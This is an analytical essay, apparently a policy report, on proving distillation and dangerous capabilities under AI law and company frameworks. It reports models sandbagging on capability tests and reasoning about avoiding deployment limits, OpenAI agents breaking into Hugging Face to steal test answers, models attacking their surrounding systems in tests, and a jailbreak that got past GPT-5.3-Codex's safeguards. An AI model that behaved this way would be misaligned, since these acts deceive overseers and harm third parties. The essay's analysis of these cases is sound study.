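In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to send Claude over 16 million prompts and training their own models on the answers (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). In June it accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). On 8 September US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation in a joint advisory. *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that Anthropic had attributed campaigns to seven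 Chinese laboratories by then or soon afterwards. OpenAI accused Moonshot at the end of September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

Account records are good evidence that somebody collected a large number of answers. The February figures average fewer than 700 prompts per account, which a busy programmer could send, so Anthropic would have had to recognise that the accounts belonged together. Linking them to a particular company takes further evidence, such as payment details or network addresses, which the operators had good reason to disguise. The House committees say federal investigations found Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which conceal where traffic comes from.

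Showing how the answers affected a particular model is even harder. If each of the 28 million responses was 1,000 tokens long, they would total 28 billion tokens, about 0.2% of a 15-trillion-token training run. A small amount of well-chosen data can improve a model considerably in the later stages of training, so the low share doesn't make the accusation implausible. But it does mean that nobody can tell from account records alone how much of a model's ability came from Claude.

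This gap became important in July, when American officials accused Moonshot of IP theft over its Kimi K3 model. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers replied that there was no evidence of distillation, and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations. The first objection is stronger, because a company can invent a new design and still train it on the outputs of another company's model.

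China's Commerce Ministry called the September advisory groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted on it. It also described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). This second argument is about whether distillation is wrong, and would make sense even if the American account of the facts were correct. In making it, the ministry ignored the difference between distilling one's own model and opening thousands of false accounts to distil a competitor's. At least one large Chinese company, ByteDance, reportedly took that difference seriously and barred its researchers from distilling competitors' models in 2023, accepting that this would slow its progress (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*).

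Neither technical evidence nor an admission has publicly settled these accusations. The American agencies support the companies, and the Chinese government rejects the claims. Zhou reports that, as of mid-October, the United States had not put any of the Chinese developers on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, over distillation.

Anthropic has made distillation harder. In October it announced that it had restricted access to Claude's written reasoning and introduced a system that looks for bulk extraction. It said these and other measures had cut the reasoning that people could extract by 90% to 99%. The company can block an account by recognising the pattern of requests, without establishing which model the answers would have trained. It says the system's false positive rate is below 0.1%. If that figure applies to accounts, up to 1,000 of every million legitimate customers could face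 limits, bans or extra charges for something they hadn't done.

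## Duties that depend on what a model can do

Some legal duties depend on what a model can do, such as whether it could plan a cyberattack. Even a complete record of the model's ancestry doesn't show this. It is now widely known that Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi, but that doesn't show whether Composer 2 has this ability. A company can look up how much compute it used to train a model, but it can discover an ability only by testing for it.

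### Capability in law and in company frameworks

Under the EU's AI Act, a systemic risk comes specifically from a model's high-impact capabilities. It must be able to spread widely as other companies build on the model, and to seriously damage the EU market, public health, security, fundamental rights or society. When the Commission designates a model itself, instead of relying on the compute presumption, it applies the criteria in Annex XIII: the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, results in benchmarks and other evaluations, reach in the EU market, and the number of registered users. Of these seven criteria, only the benchmark and evaluation results concern tested ability. The annex presumes a high market impact once a model is available to 10,000 business users in the EU, but it sets no pass mark for any test and doesn't weight the criteria.

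California's SB 53 lets companies set the thresholds. The largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and then follow it, as Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. New York's RAISE Act also relies on frameworks that companies write. Both states use compute as the first filter. A developer's duties for a particular model then depend on what it finds the model can do and what it promised to do about it, so two companies with equally capable models can have different legal duties.

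OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels in each of three areas. The table paraphrases them.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in making a known threat | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
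| AI research | Is worth as much as a very good mid-career engineer for every OpenAI researcher, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, or makes progress five times as fast for several months |

OpenAI promises not to release a model rated High without adequate safeguards. For a model rated Critical, the safeguards must also be in place during development, and OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified them.

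Some of these thresholds are impossible to test directly. No responsible company would give novices a model and ask them to make a weapon. OpenAI could confirm a fivefold research speed-up sustained for several months only after those months of very fast research. Companies therefore use proxies, such as asking a model why a laboratory procedure went wrong.

### How OpenAI rated one model

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, shows how OpenAI reached that rating.

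OpenAI started with a threat model, an account of how the model could contribute to severe harm. It studied past cyberattacks that had caused such harm and concluded that each attack had required three skills. It then chose a test for each skill.

| Skill | Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding advanced flaws | Professional-level hacking puzzles | About the same | About the same |
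| Operating consistently | CVE-Bench, with real flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% |
| Carrying out a whole attack | Cyber Range, 15 scenarios in simulated networks | 53% | 80% |

Choosing which skills to test is a judgement, because an AI-driven attack might not need the same skills as attacks by people. Choosing the scenarios is also a judgement, and it can change whether a model passes. OpenAI had added four new scenarios to Cyber Range, and GPT-5.3-Codex passed two of them. It scored 80% on all 15 scenarios but would have scored 91% on the 11 older ones alone. Its predecessor would have scored 73% instead of 53%. With a pass mark of 75%, GPT-5.3-Codex would pass and its predecessor would fail on either set, but with a pass mark of 85%, GPT-5.3-Codex would pass only on the older set.

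For each test, OpenAI decides in advance what score indicates that a model may have reached the threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach all three of these scores. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency. On CVE-Bench, the test OpenAI used for consistency, the two models' scores differed by three percentage points, or about three of the 102 attempts each model made (three at each of 34 challenges). If the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.5 points. The difference between the two ratings could therefore be due to chance, if it was based on CVE-Bench.

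OpenAI considers good results on all three tests necessary for a High rating but not sufficient, because the simulated networks lack the active defences and clutter of real ones. When GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High but could no longer rule it out, so it treated the model as High. Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews such results and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides.

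The rating triggered safeguards against misuse. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations about cybersecurity, and required identity verification from customers who often used the riskiest functions.

Irregular, an outside security company, found GPT-5.3-Codex materially similar to the two GPT-5.2 models in its *Model Evaluation* and called the High rating conservative. The model completed no scenarios in Irregular's test of longer attacks. Irregular and OpenAI could both be right, since a model may complete attacks in one set of simulated networks and fail in another. A regulator with only one of the two reports might have classified the model differently depending on which one it had.

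### Why tests give only a lower bound

Suppose a model fails a task 60 times in 60 independent attempts. If its true chance of success were p, the chance of 60 failures in a row would be (1 − p)^60, which is 5% when p is 4.9%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 5%. For n attempts without a success, the limit is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The table gives the limit for several numbers of attempts. The last column gives the probability that an attacker would succeed at least once in 100 attempts if the true rate equaled the limit.

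| Attempts, all failed | Success rates up to this remain plausible | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17% | Almost 100% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 99% |
| 299 | 1% | 63% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 10% |

OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex 16 attempts at each Cyber Range scenario and counted a single success as a pass. The model failed three scenarios, but its true success rate on each could plausibly be as high as 17%, and an attacker can try far more than 16 times if failed attempts go unnoticed. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts would pass such a test 56% of the time. Chance may explain why the older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed two scenarios that both GPT-5.2 models failed, though the newer models may have been worse at them.

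The calculation applies only to the methods the testers used. Sixty failures with one set of tools and instructions say little about what the model would do with better ones. Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance, and several results from GPT-5.3-Codex and its predecessors show how much it can matter:

- GPT-5.2 Thinking refused, wholly or partly, 30% of one set of questions about biological threats, which made it look less knowledgeable than similar models. A model that knew 80% of the answers but refused 30% of the questions at random would score only 56%. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers when it compares a model with a threshold.
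- Earlier models failed a Cyber Range scenario when they worked alone but solved it when testers supplied certain technical details. GPT-5.3-Codex didn't need the details.
- Irregular found that the model often gave up or asked for hints although its instructions told it not to, so the testers made it continue.
- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model produce new results after tens of hours of work and at least 50 million tokens. A shorter test would have missed them.

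These results come from different tests, so they can't be combined into a general figure for how much elicitation improves performance. But the gain can be large. MIRI found that step-by-step reasoning gave the same gain as a tenfold increase in training compute.

OpenAI acknowledges in its framework that any single round of testing gives a lower bound on a model's capabilities, since users may later find better methods. The company says it tries to match what a determined attacker could achieve by using the highest settings, the best available software around the model, and a version of the model that almost never refuses requests. But it has to guess which methods an attacker will think of. A model whose weights are public is even harder to assess, because people can keep training it after release.

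Test results also apply only to the model that was tested. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. For its article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Model Republic asked Google about an updated version of Deep Think. A spokesperson answered that the product ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety tests. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation, which suggested to Model Republic that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. Whether the existing evaluations applied depended on which model Deep Think used, and outsiders couldn't determine that.

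### Models that recognise a test

The discussion so far assumes that the model does its best on tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. A model that recognizes a test can behave better than usual, or it can sandbag, which means deliberately performing worse than it could.

Apollo Research tested GPT-5.3-Codex for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, before its release. According to the system card, the model sometimes underperformed on questions in subjects such as biology and chemistry, even when nobody had given it a reason to. In some cases its written reasoning mentioned avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Apollo considered deceptive behaviour rare overall, but even rare sandbagging matters for a capability threshold because a model may underperform on the questions that decide its rating.

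If a model is sandbagging, or failing on purpose, the 60 failures in the calculation are not independent evidence of inability, and 600 would be no better. OpenAI's framework offers two responses, both of which require testers to notice the sandbagging. They can find a way of testing that overcomes it, or assume a conservative upper limit on the model's ability, based on results the company believes to be honest.

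A model that knows it is taking a test can also cheat to get a higher score. In July 2026, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Stolen answers would have made the score worthless as a measure of cybersecurity skill. The theft was better evidence of hacking ability than the score could have been, but only because the agents attacked a real company.

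OpenAI later built tests that tempted its models to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing a very difficult task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its normal safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and that the newer Astra model never did. This is encouraging, but a model that recognised it was being tested could get the same result.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, places models in three tiers for loss of control. The top tier includes models so stealthy that monitoring cannot reliably detect whether they are evading human control. The stealthier a model is, the harder it is for a test to show that it belongs in this tier.

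### Acting without a clear answer

In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards with its Claude Opus 4 model because it could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model could substantially help people trying to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model could do so. OpenAI has since treated the models in its GPT-5 series as High capability in biology and chemistry, and GPT-5.3-Codex as High capability in cybersecurity. The *Frontier Governance Framework* gives this practice as an example of an appropriate safety margin.

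A precautionary rule applies when testers can't show that a model is safe, even if they also can't show that it is dangerous. In biology tests, for example, GPT-5.3-Codex scored below the median expert on a set of questions about laboratory procedures and above the median expert on a set about virology. A regulator would have trouble using these results to prove that the model could help a novice make a weapon, but the results don't rule that out.

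In August 2026 OpenAI applied the same approach to its Critical level. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical for Astra, then unreleased. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. By 1 September it had concluded that the model reached the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of known flaws, but might have learned about them in training, so OpenAI built a test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During it, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In exercises led by experts, it also produced working attacks on a well-defended browser and operating system. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

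A company can show that a model has a capability much more conclusively than it can show that the model lacks it, because one working attack proves that the attack is possible. But OpenAI still had to interpret its own Critical threshold, one version of which requires exploits in "many" hardened critical systems. The company had to decide whether exploits in a browser and an operating system were good enough evidence of that.

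The same wording had caused an argument in July. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, and on a more capable unreleased model that was not Astra. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* that several experts thought this met the definition of Critical. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, agreed, but noted that the threshold calls for exploits of all severity levels. It was unclear whether the agents' exploits included the most severe kinds. OpenAI didn't tell Nolan whether the models had met the standard. The facts of the attack were partly public by then, so the remaining disagreement was about both what the threshold meant and what the models could do.

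### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Rating GPT-5.3-Codex High in cybersecurity triggered a requirement for safeguards against malicious customers, and possibly also against the model itself. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists protections against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) for models with this rating if the company uses them on a large scale internally. In February 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these protections. The group argued that OpenAI had probably broken both its own rules and SB 53, which requires companies to follow their frameworks.

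OpenAI replied that the protections were necessary only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. It also called the framework's wording ambiguous and promised to clarify it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, answered that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

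The framework's text partly supports both readings. The column that lists the required safeguards doesn't mention autonomy, but the column beside it describes the risk as coming from models that could bypass OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI can argue that the safeguards exist to address that risk and aren't necessary without it. But elsewhere the framework lists a lack of autonomy among the claims a company could make to argue that a model is safe from misalignment. That suggests OpenAI should have made the argument in a formal report on its safeguards, rather than using it as a reason not to need the safeguards. The Midas Project's reading seems more natural on this point.

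OpenAI monitored internal use of the model, but checked activity only afterwards. It acknowledged in the system card that this monitoring would not have been adequate for such a report.

If OpenAI's reading is correct, the case depends on a second capability that is even harder to test. The company said it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxies and its own experts' judgement. In the same system card, it also reported that the model's performance on Cyber Range suggested improved autonomy over long tasks. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and argued that OpenAI could not prove this one lacked the ability.

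OpenAI used opposite defaults for the two capabilities. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but treated long-range autonomy as absent because it had not found enough evidence of it. If it had applied the cybersecurity default to autonomy too, the framework would have required the protections against misalignment on either reading. OpenAI could have had good reasons for the difference, since the model may have scored well below the level that worried the company on its proxy tests for autonomy. But the framework doesn't specify what that level is.

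When the agents in the July attack operated for days, Johnston asked again where the safeguards were. The attack is strong evidence about the models involved, but those models were newer than GPT-5.3-Codex, so it can't show what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February.

No official finding on the February allegation has become public. California's Attorney General, who enforces SB 53, declined at the time to confirm or deny any investigation. In September his office announced an investigation into OpenAI, and on 16 November it sued the company over the Hugging Face attack. The caption of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53, but the complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its internal policies. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered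 changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI said the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) explains that the unfair competition law sets penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. But the state is also asking for court orders and any profits from the alleged violations, which could matter far more to OpenAI than either penalty.

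### New frameworks and missing tiers

OpenAI now has two frameworks. It names the *Frontier Governance Framework* as the one SB 53 requires, and also uses it as its public summary for the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The *Preparedness Framework* remains the company's own approach. For cybersecurity, and for biological and chemical threats, the top two tiers in the new document closely match High and Critical in the old one. However, the new tier tables describe only capabilities and omit the old table's instruction to halt development at Critical. OpenAI may still keep that promise, but California would probably find it harder to enforce now that it is in a document OpenAI doesn't present as its legal framework.

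The new framework soon led to a second allegation. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI had committed to assigning each new model a tier in four categories: cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project found no tiers in the safety reports for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53 and pointed to its ratings under the *Preparedness Framework*. A reader can convert Astra's Critical rating into the top tier for cyber offence. But the *Preparedness Framework* has no rating for loss of control as such, which the July attack had made the category of greatest public interest.

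OpenAI could defend itself by pointing out that the new framework promises to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable" and describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. Still, this allegation should be easier to settle than the one in February. The Attorney General would have to find out whether OpenAI assigned the tiers and whether it had promised to publish them, but not how autonomous a model was.

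OpenAI also plans to revise its *Preparedness Framework*, and wrote in the 2025 version that it expected to do so before any model reached Critical. The revision was still only a plan on 18 August 2026, eleven days after OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical for Astra, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). By then OpenAI had already begun requiring monitoring for all training and evaluations that involved tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. There is also disagreement about who makes the assessments. The *Financial Times* reported the preparedness team's disbandment in July, which OpenAI disputes, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

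Anthropic loosened its policy in February 2026 by dropping its commitment to pause unilaterally. OpenAI's framework has a narrower exception that lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. The reduction must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI's safeguards must stay stronger than the competitor's. To use the exception, OpenAI would have to classify the competitor's model, which it can access less than its own.

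### What precaution costs

A simple calculation shows why companies might accept safeguards that could turn out to be unnecessary. Let p be the probability that an unprotected model leads to severe harm, H the size of the harm, e the share of it that safeguards would prevent, and c their cost. Safeguards are worthwhile if

p × e × H > c.

OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Suppose, using invented figures, that the harm would be $200 billion, and that safeguards would prevent half of it but cost $1 billion in delays and lost business. The safeguards are worthwhile if the probability of harm is above 1%. With stakes this high, a company would often be right to act long before it had proof.

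However, precaution can delay training and require more computation. OpenAI paused an important kind of training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. It estimates that its new monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computation as the work it monitors. Some of this was a response to the Hugging Face attack, so precaution about Astra's rating doesn't explain all of it.

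Precaution can also block customers' legitimate work. OpenAI tested the monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex on deliberately difficult examples, including borderline requests and attacks that had fooled an earlier version. Among the items it flagged, 63% of user prompts and 76% of the model's answers were outside the categories it was supposed to catch. These rates would be different for ordinary traffic. But many people who ask about security flaws want to fix them, and blocking their work leaves the flaws open. OpenAI adds that false alarms can delay the discovery of malicious users.

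Safeguards also do not prevent all misuse. In about ten hours, the UK AI Security Institute found a single message that could get past the protections on GPT-5.3-Codex, although it needed repeated attempts. In the formula, weak safeguards mean a low e, so justifying the same cost requires a higher probability of harm.

Outsiders also learn less from a precautionary rating. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High because it could not rule that level out. A later model might be rated High because it had broken into well-defended systems, and a customer or regulator who sees only the rating couldn't tell the two cases apart. A precautionary rating is also hard to lower, because tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do. OpenAI could rule out High in AI research for GPT-5.3-Codex because the model did too poorly on the relevant tests. Once models pass every test of the skills a capability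 requires, testers will need direct evidence about the capability itself, and for biological weapons they can't safely get all of it.

Enforcing the companies' own frameworks can discourage precaution. OpenAI had said that good scores on all three cyber tests were not sufficient for a High rating. If it had left GPT-5.3-Codex below High on that basis, the framework's protections against misalignment would not have applied, and the Midas Project would have had no basis for its February complaint. A company that learns from this may classify its next borderline model less cautiously, or write thresholds so vague that nobody can show it has crossed them.

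A legal duty to act whenever a capability can't be ruled out would remove some of that temptation. It would also reward better testing, since a company could avoid the safeguards only by producing good evidence that its model was not capable enough to need them. If the duty applies only after tests show a capability, the company that tests least has the fewest duties. The choice between these rules matters because companies' testing varies so much. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly for its broad set of evaluations, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades for safety overall. But the "can't rule out" standard needs a limit too, or a regulator could demand safeguards against every capability that nobody had thought to test.

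## Making the regulated company declare or prove the classification

A duty to act whenever a company can't rule out a dangerous capability puts the burden of uncertainty on the company. Lawmakers can do something similar with other triggers, without changing them, by requiring the company, which usually knows more than the authority, to declare whether it meets the trigger, prove that it doesn't, or keep the evidence. This improves deterrence only if it raises the chance of punishment for firms that break the rule (q) by more than it raises the chance for firms that obey it (r).

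### A hiring law that let employers decide whether it applied

New York City tried the simplest version, in which each company classifies itself and tells nobody the result. Since July 2023, the city's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify applicants. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool counts only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. Coverage therefore depends partly on how recruiters make decisions, and the law may cover only one of two employers that use identical software.

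*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found that 18 employers had published an audit and 13 a notice. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had an audit. The researchers also wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs.

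These low figures don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no published audit may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool is out of scope, may never have heard of the law, or may have paid for an audit and kept it private. The researchers call this "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that comply, but they can't work out how many don't because nobody knows how many employers the law covers.

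An employer could also save money by not publishing its audit. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a published audit could cost more than that if it helped rejected applicants win a discrimination case. By a common American rule of thumb, a hiring method deserves a closer look if it selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. Of the 386 such ratios in the published audits, only nine were below 80%. Yet in interviews for a companion study, people in the auditing business said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below 80%. Several had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

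The city's enforcement made it even safer for employers to say nothing. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection mostly waited for complaints, but applicants can seldom tell what software an employer uses or how much the employer relies on it. The state comptroller audited the department's work and published the results in December 2025. When the auditors phoned the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper. The auditors also reviewed 32 companies that the department had already checked, and found at least 17 possible problems where the department had found one.

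Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* notes that those 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits. An employer therefore faced almost no risk of review unless it posted an audit. For employers that wrongly declared themselves exempt, q was close to zero and may even have been lower than r for employers that had tried to comply.

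The department agreed to adopt ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a process for finding violators without a complaint, arguing that it had no evidence of widespread violations. But a complaint system that didn't work would produce no such evidence, whether or not violations were widespread. The department may become more active. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, it has more money and staff, a new research division and an early focus on algorithmic decisions. The city has had a similar problem with its own software. A state audit criticised it for relying on agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

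### Declaring an exemption

The New York figures would have been far more informative if employers that considered themselves exempt had been required to file a statement with their reasons. An employer that used a hiring tool and had filed neither an audit nor a statement would then clearly be in breach. An inspector would need to show only that the employer used a tool, not how much weight recruiters gave it.

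The EU takes this approach to "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in areas such as hiring and credit. A provider may conclude that a system meant for one of these areas is exempt because it poses no significant risk. Before selling the system, the provider must still document that assessment and register the system in an EU database, and authorities can request the assessment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, shortened the database entry but kept these duties.

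If an authority disagrees with the assessment, the provider gets a period to bring the system into compliance. The European Commission's *Article 80* allows a fine for the misclassification itself only if the authority establishes that the provider misclassified the system "in order to circumvent" the rules. This keeps r low, because an honest mistake leads to a correction instead of a fine. It also lowers q, because intent is hard to prove. The written assessment should help, because a provider that called a tool marginal in its registration and decisive in its sales brochure would struggle to explain the difference. The main high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027, so nobody yet knows how honestly providers will assess their systems.

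Under California's SB 53, a developer that believes its model took less than 10^26 operations to train does not have to publish anything or justify that belief to anyone. The state's Attorney General would have to suspect the company before asking about the model's compute. However, the law requires a yearly review of its definitions, the first due by 1 January 2027, and the reviewers must consider whether parties other than the developer can verify who is covered.

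### Penalties for false answers and refusals

A company's declaration is worth little if the company risks nothing by lying. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Neither ban covers statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

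The good-faith exception keeps r low by protecting companies that turn out to be wrong about something uncertain. It also protects some companies whose errors are not accidental. OpenAI had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy when it judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it. A court could hardly find such a statement false without a better measure than the company's, and even if it did, it would still have to decide whether the statement had been unreasonable.

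The penalty is also small. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million per violation and added the good-faith exception. Even with perfect enforcement, a $1 million fine would deter only lies worth less than $1 million, and a large developer could gain far more than that by avoiding a month's delay to a release. The ban covers every frontier developer, but the civil penalty applies only to those above the revenue limit, so a smaller company that lied would break SB 53 without owing anything under its penalty clause.

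The April 2024 version of an earlier bill, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), would have required a developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury. The governor vetoed a later version. A personal penalty discourages false certification because the officer faces a criminal charge while most of the gain goes to the company. But perjury requires the officer to have known that the statement was false, so the bill would have given executives a reason to avoid learning awkward facts, such as the compute total.

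The AI Act also punishes companies for obstructing an investigation, whatever the investigation would have found. Article 101, as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, lets the Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model that

- breaks the relevant rules of the Act,
- ignores a request for information or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer,
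- fails to carry out a measure the Commission has requested, or
- doesn't give the Commission access to a model it wants to evaluate.

The maximum in each case is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the provider must have acted intentionally or negligently. (Christoph gives a cap of 1% for withheld information and blocked evaluations, but the article itself sets a single cap for all four.)

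The Commission can prove that a company refused to provide a document much more easily than it can prove that the company failed to declare a systemic-risk model. It knows whether it asked for the document and whether it received it, so it can punish nearly every company that refuses and almost none that cooperates, without having to find out how much compute was used in training. The penalty for refusing also has to be large enough, because a company that expects to lose 3% of turnover if the truth comes out would rather pay 1% to keep it hidden.

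Misleading answers are harder to deal with because the authority has to discover that they are misleading. The size of the fine for misleading the authority, relative to the fine for the underlying breach, matters here. Suppose a company with €10 billion in turnover has broken a rule that carries a maximum fine of 3% of turnover, and a truthful answer would reveal the breach. If the authority always imposes the maximum and adds the fines together, answering truthfully costs the company €300 million.

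| Who asks | Maximum fine for a misleading answer | Total cost if the authority discovers the lie | Lying pays if the chance of discovery is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office, about a general-purpose model | 3% | €600 million | 50% |
| National authority, about unmarked AI images | 1% | €400 million | 75% |

Article 99, which Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII* reproduces, sets the lower cap for answers to national authorities. The table probably overstates how often companies would lie, because it leaves out damaged reputations and the many employees who would have to go along. But it shows that authorities still need independent evidence even when lying is fined, because a liar with no chance of being discovered pays nothing under either cap. The fine does make partial evidence more useful. An authority couldn't prove a breach with a rough outside estimate of a model's compute, but it could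 ask the company for its own figure, and the company would have to guess how much the authority already knew.

These fines are also a risk for companies that mean to comply but answer carelessly. WSGR Data Advisor recommends that providers set up legal review and accuracy checks before any request arrives, a modest cost for a large company. The risk is greater when the question has no exact answer, such as whether a model is "substantially" derived from another. An authority that fined a provider for its honest view on such a question would raise r without catching anyone.

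### Presumptions the company can rebut

The EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold creates a rebuttable presumption, so uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous favours the regulator. It would favour the company if the regulator had to prove the danger.

The next table covers 100 hypothetical models above a compute threshold, 60 dangerous and 40 harmless. All its rates are invented. In the first row, the regulator proves its case against half of the dangerous models and, wrongly, against 5% of the harmless ones. In the other two rows, the companies have to rebut a presumption, and 10% of those with dangerous models succeed.

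| Who must prove what | Dangerous models with extra duties | Harmless models with extra duties | Difference between the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator must prove danger | 30 of 60 | 2 of 40 | 45 points |
| Company must rebut, and 80% with harmless models can | 54 of 60 | 8 of 40 | 70 points |
| Company must rebut, but only 40% with harmless models can | 54 of 60 | 24 of 40 | 30 points |

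The presumption catches more dangerous models in both cases, but it separates them from harmless ones better only if companies with harmless models can usually prove that they are harmless. That depends on whether the evidence exists and what it costs. A large developer can run more tests. A university that has merged several open models may know little about how the original developers trained them, and may be unable to pay for the tests that would show the merged model is harmless.

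A company that must prove several things at once may also evade the tests by switching at random between systems that fail different tests. Singh and colleagues show that a checklist can therefore be unenforceable even if each item would be enforceable alone.

Presumptions work worst when the accused has no better evidence than the accuser. If a university presumed that an essay was AI-generated whenever a detector flagged it, a student who had written it in one sitting, in a program that saved no earlier versions, would have no way to rebut the presumption. A developer accused of building its model on Qwen is better placed, because it can produce copies of the model saved early in training.

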